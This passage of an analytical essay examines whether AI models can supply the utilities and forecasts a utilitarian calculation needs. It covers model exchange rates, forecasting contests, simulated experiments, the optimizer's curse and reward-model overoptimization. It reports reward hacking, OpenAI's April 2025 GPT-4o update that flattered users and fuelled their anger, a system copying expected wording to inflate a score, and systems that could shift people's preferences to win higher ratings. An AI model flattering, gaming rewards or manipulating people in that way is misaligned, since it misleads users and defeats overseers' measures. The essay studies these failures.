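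An exchange rate of ten is less informative than it sounds, because a large rate can come from a slight leaning towards one country combined with little sensitivity to the number of people saved. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. If d is 0.5 and a is 1, the rate is 1.6. If a is only 0.22, because the model's answers hardly depend on how many people are saved, the same d gives a rate of about 10.

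The rates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries on two rating scales, using GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, some countries again came out ahead of others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, when they could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in at least 48 per cent of cases, and at least one model did so every time.

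Spelling out who would die under each option also cuts GPT-4o's rate from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, perhaps because the original wording could mean "which is better news?" instead of "whom would you save?"

These results don't prove that the hierarchy is meaningless. "No preference" is the answer a company would want its chatbot to give, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that a model may deny favouring any country while its choices follow a consistent pattern. But the numbers clearly aren't stable enough to set how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. Models can be inconsistent even about everyday goods. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models about flights, flats and hotel rooms on behalf of a person with stated wishes, and concluded that their answers to different types of question did not fit any single utility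 in dollars.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the fitted utilities influence anything else a model does. They first repeated the measurements on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

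| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, so they had room to improve, but promising outcomes they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. Their writing got worse for harmful causes, so a promised outcome can affect a model's work, at least where training has probably taught it to avoid something. The hierarchy could still affect a model's answer when a hospital asks it to pick one of two patients, which is much closer to the forced choices than to an essay competition.

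A coherent exchange rate that nobody chose shows that a model's answers follow a regular pattern. Smart and colleagues question whether this is surprising, since developers train models with methods based on rational choice theory. Such training might explain the consistency, but not why Pakistan ranks above the United States. That order presumably comes from the training text or raters' judgments, though the experiments don't identify the source.

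A coherent pattern of choices isn't necessarily a good one. A program that always saved people from the country whose name comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and its choices would be perfectly predictable. For a utilitarian, the value of saving someone depends on how good the rest of their life would be for them and for the others it affects. An exchange rate would be evidence about this value only if we had some reason to think the model's answers track it, and a good fit to the model's other answers doesn't give us one.

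Developers can replace a rate of exchange that nobody chose with one chosen deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played every member using profiles drawn from American census data. Retraining raised the Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73 to 91 per cent.

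## Can learned models predict the consequences that a calculation needs?

The council can't use the weights and utilities without an estimate of what closing the street would do. The probabilities, p(s | a), provide that estimate, and they suit machine learning better than the formula's other terms because forecasts can be checked against what happens.

The council doesn't need an exact figure. In the original example, closing the street is worth 6 in total if drivers give up the trip and −3 if they drive past Tom's house instead. If p is the probability that they give it up, the closure is worth

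6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3

so it does more good than harm whenever p is above one third.

### Forecasting public events

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

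Four of the ten human professionals beat every individual bot. Pooling more bots doesn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

ForecastBench, another contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters in July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the contest in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

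These results answer Robbins's doubts about prediction better than anything available in his day, but they mostly concern public events whose outcomes appear in news or statistics fairly soon. A utilitarian sum also depends on effects that nobody reports, such as where drivers go when one street closes, and on what happens to people who never appear in the news.

### Individual lives

Predictions of what will happen to particular people are much less accurate. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues drew on a study that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. They used more than 15,000 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and ninth birthday, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. These included household income,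 suspension from school and how often the child ate breakfast on school days.

For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models with different algorithms, settings and selections of the data. They chose the best model on one set of families and measured its accuracy on another, because when so many models are compared, the best model's score on the first set is partly due to luck.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The researchers also compared each chosen model with a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06.

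A few outcomes were fairly predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, the child's sex and height at age nine were enough to match the winning model's score. Complex modelling had seemed to succeed there because the best single predictor, the child's sex, gave an R² of only 0.33.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, investigated why lives in the same study are so hard to predict. They started from a standard formula:

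expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from the difference between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. A better algorithm can reduce only learning error. To lower irreducible error, researchers have to collect different information or predict a different outcome.

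The team then interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best algorithm predicted. Bella had a happy early childhood, but her father died after the last survey that the algorithms could use, and she eventually dropped out of high school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but an actual average of 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term the grades covered, he had moved his desk to the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered when his mother found out. The interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

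Interviews can't measure how much of the error is irreducible, though. Cantrell and colleagues used established algorithms with data on only about 2,000 families. Newer methods with millions of training cases might do much better.

### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They first used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Selected teams then used government registers covering the whole population, which gave them about four million people to train on. The registers include income, education, housing and family ties.

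About 85 per cent of the people in the registers had no new child, so a model that always predicted "no child" would be right that often without finding any new parents. The organisers therefore scored models by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a new child) and recall (the share of actual new parents whom the model found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

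F1 is 1 for perfect predictions and low if either precision or recall is low. A model that always predicts "no child" has an F1 of 0.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model using the survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Best model using the registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |

These scores exaggerate the survey's lead. A larger share of people had a child in the survey (22 per cent) than in the registers, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When the researchers adjusted the survey data to match the registers, the survey model's score fell to 0.63. Still, a model trained on about a thousand survey cases did at least as well as one that used records of an entire country.

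The survey asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. Predictions based on that answer alone had an F1 score of 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the models submitted for the survey beat it. Predictions based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children together scored 0.25. People's plans contain a lot of information that registers lack, so the council might learn more by asking drivers what they would do than by buying their location data.

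More data and newer methods did not solve the problem. Models trained on the register data nearly stopped improving after about 100,000 training cases. A transformer trained on people's life histories and a language model trained on the same records rewritten as text both scored 0.57, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of new parents.

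Some of the remaining prediction error is due to chance. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and the wish for a child within three years were the only characteristics that affected births. Each month, couples who wanted a child had some probability of conceiving, and each pregnancy had some probability of failing. A few couples who did not want a child had one because contraception failed. A model given all three characteristics still made mistakes. Its F1 on the survey was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1 per cent of births and 0.86 if it caused 17 per cent. On the registers, its F1 was 0.96 and 0.88 respectively.

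The true ceiling is probably lower, because couples in the simulation who want a child start trying at once and never change their minds, lose a job or separate. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.76 and the simulated ceiling comes from such events and how much from facts that researchers could have recorded.

As with wellbeing, such errors matter less for estimating totals than for choosing whom to help. A town can plan its nurseries without knowing which couples will have a baby, but no service can yet reliably identify a child like Bella at age nine.

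### What will happen and what an action would change

Most forecasts describe what will happen if people keep acting much as they usually do. The formula requires a prediction of what would happen if someone took a particular action, and a model that is excellent at ordinary forecasting can still be poor at this.

Suppose a model learns from 100 streets that councils have closed, 80 quiet and 20 busy. Drivers gave up the trip on 90 per cent of the quiet streets and 30 per cent of the busy ones, which makes 78 streets. The model therefore correctly predicts that drivers have given up the trip on 78 per cent of closed streets. Asha's street is busy, so p is 0.3 and closing it is worth −0.3. Using the overall rate, p = 0.78, would wrongly put the value at about 4.

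If the data include traffic counts, the model can compare Asha's street with other busy ones. This comparison doesn't work if councils chose the streets for reasons nobody recorded, such as a councillor's knowledge of local shortcuts, no matter how many streets the data cover.

Experiments avoid the problem. If a coin toss determines which streets close, the closed and open streets are alike on average in every other respect, recorded or not, so the difference between their average outcomes is an estimate of the average effect of closing a street.

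Experiments are slow and expensive, and no council can run one for every plan it considers. A model that could predict an experiment's results in advance would be much closer to what the formula needs than a model that forecasts news events.

### Simulated experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, some people might read a message and others not, and everyone then answers the same question. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary participant, showed it the material and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people and took the difference between the groups as the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85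 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects from 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain it. In a separate collection of 15 "megastudies" with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

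Results are less clear outside surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the original study found low correlations for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, and for differences between demographic groups. The method in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reached 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, but did worse on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Its accuracy may also be inflated because some of the papers were in the models' training data.

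A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4's predictions were around twice as large as the real effects. If a leaflet campaign does 2 units of good and costs 3, a prediction of 4 units would make it look worthwhile. Doubling wouldn't matter to a government that only wanted to choose the best of several equally priced leaflets, but a utilitarian has to compare benefits with costs.

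*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how easily a model can appear to predict effect sizes correctly. It reanalyses 156 comparisons from the same 70 experiments, counting a prediction as a match if, allowing for statistical uncertainty, it lay within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of the effects, but predicting no effect every time would have matched 72, because many of the real effects were small.

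GPT-4's predictions did contain information, since they matched 16 effects that a prediction of zero missed, and a model with no real response to the treatments would match 1.6 on average. Shao and colleagues then rescaled the predictions, using the other studies to work out the correction for each study. Before rescaling, GPT-4's squared error was 10 per cent lower than that of always predicting zero. Afterwards it was 66 per cent lower, and the matches rose to 76. So the model had learned a good deal about which treatments work better than others, and earlier experiments on people supplied the scale.

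A newer model can instead underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments that told people how many others favour action on climate change. Real participants' beliefs about what others think moved by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 in the simulation. Halving predictions, as a correction for GPT-4, therefore won't work for every model, and a developer would need to check each new model against human results.

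### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Often there is no experiment to check against, so researchers check whether the simulated answers look like real ones, with similar averages and differences between groups. But an effect is a difference between two answers, and realistic answers can give the wrong difference. Suppose people rate their support for a policy at 60 without a message and 62 with it. One model predicts 50 and 52, which is 10 points too low both times, but it gets the effect right. Another predicts 61 and 59, which are much closer to the real ratings but imply that the message reduces support.

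Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this happens in practice. They used a climate experiment with 11 treatments and 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models, and two kinds of regression trained on human answers, predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action on a scale from 0 to 100.

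| | Average error in people's answers | Average error in the treatments' effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted answers almost as accurately as the regressions did, but their error in predicting effects was about twice that of the regressions. Across countries, realism and accuracy on effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10.

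Choosing a method by its realism made the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, all three produced their most realistic answers, but the estimated effects got worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error in effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt asked the models to reason from a person's values through their beliefs to their sense of obligation. It improved the estimates in 8 of 9 combinations, but a developer who looked only at realism would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

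The errors arise partly because the models overstate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that improved the predicted effects raised the correlation to 0.75. Li and Ji tested small models that are now old, so current ones may make smaller errors. Even with better models, though, a simulation's realism would not be a valid test of its predicted effects.

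People react to one another, which adds another source of error. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats their first choice. A human second player who can see that choice copies it, while a simulated one does the opposite. Each simulated player is still equally likely to pick 0 or 1, just like the humans. But when the second player can see the first player's choice, the chance that the two agree rises from 50 to 100 per cent among humans and falls from 50 to 0 per cent in the simulation.

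Zheng and colleagues tested models on 30 classic social experiments. The best score was 0.847 when they asked models directly which way a treatment would change the result, and 0.453 when simulated participants acted out the experiment. Results tended to be worse when the treatment worked through a longer chain of causes. For the council, this suggests first asking a model what usually happens when a street closes, before building a simulation of every driver. Whether drivers use Tom's street depends on how many others do, so a small error about one driver's reactions could spread through the whole simulation.

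### Too many futures to count

Even with a perfect model of the town, the council would still have a lot of calculation to do. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If ingredients can taste good separately but terrible together, like pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes, a diner who wants the best salad has to consider every combination. With n ingredients, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads. Thirty ingredients give more than a billion, and imagining the taste of one per second would take 34 years.

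Closing one street sends traffic to others, so a council deciding which streets to close can't score each one separately and add up the results. A computer that scored a billion plans per second would take about a second to score every plan for 30 streets, about 37 years for 60, and about 37,000 years for 70. Possible futures multiply too. If events can go ten ways each year, there are ten billion possible histories of the next ten years.

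Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. If the work doubles with each added element, the problem soon becomes too large for any computer to solve. Stenseke finds intractable problems in planning, in working out causes and in acting on partial information, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

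That conclusion applies to machines that always find the best action, even in the worst case. Bentham did not expect that of legislators, and good approximations often take much less computation. For example, streets at opposite ends of a town hardly affect each other, so a planner can treat them separately and end up with a plan that is only slightly worse.

A computer can estimate an average without listing every possible future, by drawing futures at random from the model and averaging their values. The typical error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of draws, however many futures are possible. The closure is worth 6 with probability 0.7 and −3 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.1. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is typically within 0.04 of the true average.

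Random draws can miss rare disasters. A one-in-a-million catastrophe will be absent from 99 per cent of samples of 10,000 futures. If it would reduce utility by ten million units, it lowers the expected value by 10, which is more than enough to reverse the decision. Averaging also cannot correct a faulty model. If each step in a simulated history has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, only 37 per cent of histories are still right after 100 steps.

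### Effects that go on for centuries

The philosopher James Lenman raised a deeper problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Small actions can change who is born. If a driver takes a longer route, gets home a few minutes later and conceives a child with his partner that night, a different sperm may reach the egg. The couple would then have a different child, with different friends, a different job and different descendants. These effects persist because each new person changes the lives of others. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

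If the right action is the one with the best consequences over all time, the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of what matters. Lenman concludes that we have almost no idea which actions are right by that standard.

The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Write the value of closing the street as

V = F + L

where F is the foreseeable part, 3.3, and L is the difference that closing makes in the distant future. Closing the street might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but leaving it open might do so too, and the council has no evidence that either is more likely. For every possible value of L, its opposite is equally probable. The expected value of L is therefore zero, and the expected value of V is 3.3.

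Even with this reply, the council cannot tell which option will turn out better. If L follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3,300, closing the street has only a 50.04 per cent chance of being the better choice. But the utilitarian formula ranks options by expected value, which is still 3.3 higher for closing the street.

Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies equal probabilities. He also thinks the remaining reason is very weak, like a D-Day commander's reason to reject a plan because it would break a dog's leg, when he can't tell which of two plans would lose fewer lives. The reason does seem that weak, but this isn't much of an objection, because a weak reason is enough to decide between two options if the evidence on everything else is exactly balanced.

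Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the reply for cases like the driver's late return, which she calls simple cluelessness. She argues that it fails where we have particular reasons to expect long-run effects in both directions. If a charity protects children from malaria, for example, more of them will survive, which may increase the population or may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population may strain resources, or it may bring more inventions and faster growth. Because these arguments are asymmetrical, we can't assume that they balance.

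The same could be true of the street. Closing it might make the town centre more pleasant, so that people live closer together and drive less for decades. Or it might push families out to suburbs where they drive more. Suppose the long-run effect is worth either 1,000 or −1,000, and q is the probability that it is good. Closing the street is then worth

3.3 + 1,000q − 1,000(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is above about 49.8 per cent. If all the council can say is that q lies somewhere between 49 and 51 per cent, the closure is worth anything from −16.7 to 23.3. Treating q as exactly 50 per cent would give an answer, but the council has no evidence for that figure over 49. An extra benefit of 1 for Asha wouldn't settle the matter either, just as adding cream did not make the pie better than the sorbet.

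Machine learning can help with some links in these chains. Researchers can find out within a few decades how child survival affects birth rates, and within a few years whether people move when streets close. A model trained on such results could narrow the range for q. But AI systems' forecasting record comes from questions whose answers soon became known. No one can score a forecast about the year 2500, so no one can check whether a model's estimate of 51 per cent should have been 49.

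A defender of the council's calculation could say that my example's figure of 1,000 is far too large. Towns reopen streets, and people get used to new routes, so the predictable effects of a small change may well fade within a few years. The symmetry argument works for the effects that do last for centuries, through changes in who is born. I find this plausible for one street but much less plausible for policies that deliberately change the climate or the size of a population.

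### Trying it out

For small, reversible decisions, the council can rely less on forecasts by trying the plan first. It could block the street with planters for six weeks, count the cars outside Tom's house, and keep the planters only if drivers give up the trip. With the original probability of 0.7, the trial is worth 0.7 × 6, or 4.2, compared with 3.3 for closing the street permanently without a trial. With a probability of only 0.3, the trial is still worth 1.8, while closing the street outright is worth −0.3. The council has to subtract the burden of the trial itself, including six bad weeks for Tom if it goes wrong.

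Language models can make trials cheaper by helping to narrow down what to test. A health service with 50 possible messages about vaccination could have a model rank them and then test the top five on real people. The test would measure the size of each message's effect, which the service needs to know to decide whether any of them is worth its cost. Bickley reports that model predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

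No such test exists for a policy whose main effects are a century away. A government that pays people to have more children can measure how many extra births result, but neither a six-week trial nor a forecasting record offers much evidence about whether a larger population will be better off in 2150.

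## Does the estimate stay accurate when a system maximises it?

A council that compares two street plans needs fairly little from its estimates. With learned models, it could instead generate a thousand plans, predict the utility of each, and adopt the one with the highest score. The estimates can be right on average across all thousand plans and still be far too high for the one it adopts.

### The best-looking of a thousand plans

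Suppose utility means life satisfaction, and the plans' true utilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the true utility plus an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.33. True utility then accounts for 1/(1 + 2.33), or 30 per cent, of the variance in the estimates. That matches the R² of about 0.3 that wellbeing predictors reach with survey data.

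The estimates then have a standard deviation of √3.33, or 1.83. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan has an estimate of about 5.9. Its true utility averages only 0.3 × 5.9, or about 1.8. A plan wins partly by being good and partly by having a large positive error, which here makes up 70 per cent of the winning estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts that Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse.

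Selection is still well worth doing. A plan picked at random has an average utility of 0, and a council with perfect information would get 3.2. The council therefore gets more than half of the possible gain even with rather poor estimates.

The council can also easily correct the overstatement if it knows how noisy its estimates are. Multiplying each estimate by 0.3 reduces the winner's from 5.9 to 1.8. The same plan still comes first, but the correction matters if carrying it out means giving up benefits worth 3 in the same units, because the uncorrected estimate would make the plan look well worth doing.

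If some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinking them can also change which plan ranks first. An estimate of 4 with an R² of 0.3 shrinks to 1.2, while an estimate of 2 with an R² of 0.8 shrinks to 1.6, so the second plan should be chosen. Companies have the same problem when they test many product changes and launch the ones that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for such tests at Meta that shrinks each result by a different amount.

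### When comparing more options makes things worse

With errors of this kind, the winner's true utility keeps rising as the council compares more plans, though its estimate rises faster. This depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each plan also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a software fault that adds 20 to its estimate. If the council compares enough plans, a faulty one almost always wins, and it is usually no better than a plan picked at random.

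| Plans compared | Winner's average true utility, ordinary errors | With the occasional fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 0.75 |

The fault hardly affects R² in a small sample of plans, because most such samples contain no faulty plan. It causes harm when the council searches through many plans.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.) Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough for one extreme error to outweigh many moderate ones. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, then as the score required for selection rises, the selected option's expected utility falls back to that of a random option. If the errors are instead sufficiently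 light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, the selected option's expected utility grows without bound.

The usual safeguard also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. It limits how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose training makes a chatbot give a certain answer once in a thousand times instead of once in a million. The divergence is only 0.006, compared with 5.9 for always picking the best of 1,000 answers. But if the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 10,000, the average score rises by about 10.

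Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two small reward models of the time. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, and when they searched for text with extreme scores, they found none. This is reassuring about rare, extreme errors, but less so about errors in general, because they accept that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

### What happens to reward models

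*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this question. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

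They optimised in two ways: by picking the best of n answers, and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

best of n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models learned almost nothing.

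Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-curve errors can't produce this fall, because they would make the gold score rise steadily. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of what can. A chatbot gives each of two ordinary answers 49 per cent of the time and a third answer 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of. The reward rises with quality across the chatbot's normal output, so a developer who checked it there would be satisfied. But the third answer has the highest reward, so training makes the chatbot give it more and more often.

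Some imperfect rewards cause no decline. A model that scores every answer 5 points too high still picks the right one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes 2025 work in which Khalaf and colleagues found several possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. It also reports a case without a reward model, in which a prompt change raised the measured match between a system's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system was copying the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

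Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows like

√min(ln M, K)

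where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement. Picking the best of n answers uses up about ln n − 1 of the limit, so ten times as much data justifies choosing from at most about ten times as many answers.

The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, even when random errors flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. Under either formula, extra data brings diminishing gains. Aouad and colleagues conclude that training against a reward model resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many draws from a bell curve, much like the council choosing among its thousand plans. Their gold standard is itself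 a model, so the experiments leave out any faults in human judgment.

### The flattering update

Human judgment was part of the problem when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

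Before release, OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the model's results on other behaviour tests generally looked good. A small user trial also went well, but OpenAI assesses such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well on all three. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

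In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not if the system changed people so that they never regretted it.

### Changing the person instead of the outcome

A system that maximises Tom's rating of his street could raise it by reducing the traffic, by persuading him not to mind traffic, or by getting him to tick a higher number while he feels just as bad. If the system learns only from his ratings, its training doesn't favour reducing the traffic over the other two.

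Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the second possibility, where the preferences themselves change. They write θₜ for everything about a person at time t that affects how they judge events, such as their beliefs, moods and preferences. R(eₜ, θ) is the reward that someone in state θ would give to event eₜ. If θ changes from θ₀ at the start to θ_H at the end, the total reward could be any of these:

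initial: Σₜ R(eₜ, θ₀)

final: Σₜ R(eₜ, θ_H)

moment by moment: Σₜ R(eₜ, θₜ)

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob would currently rate each showing at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a believer, in which case it keeps him one | It locks in his first views and would undo a later change of mind |
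| Bob at the end | Converts him, even if there is time for only one step | It ignores his objections beforehand |
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three steps | It accepts one bad step to get a Bob who is easier to please |

If leaving him alone counts as 0, three steps of conspiracy theories score higher in the last row, at −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to social media feeds trained on engagement, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard chatbot training is closer to judging by preferences at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

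Judging by a person's initial preferences can lead a system to change them for the worse, even though it looks like the safest option. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him, and keeps pushing him to write even after he comes to hate the life.

More cautious rules forbid too much. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would rate at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. It would also stop a good teacher. If we replace the conspiracy theories with difficult music that Bob dislikes until he understands it, the numbers can stay the same, so the rule would still forbid the system to act, even though many people would want it to go ahead.

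Someone who takes utility to be pleasure can accept the third rule. If Bob really enjoys his new beliefs, converting him is good for him, and any objection must be about the effects on other people. The rule is harder to defend if utility is satisfied preference. Adding −100 to +100 assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after his conversion. This is the same problem as comparing Ann's utility with Ben's, but within one person's life.

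### How far can AI move people?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give away an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

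The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only matched the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

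AI's effect on attitudes mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. In the donation experiment, AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about 4.5 months later.

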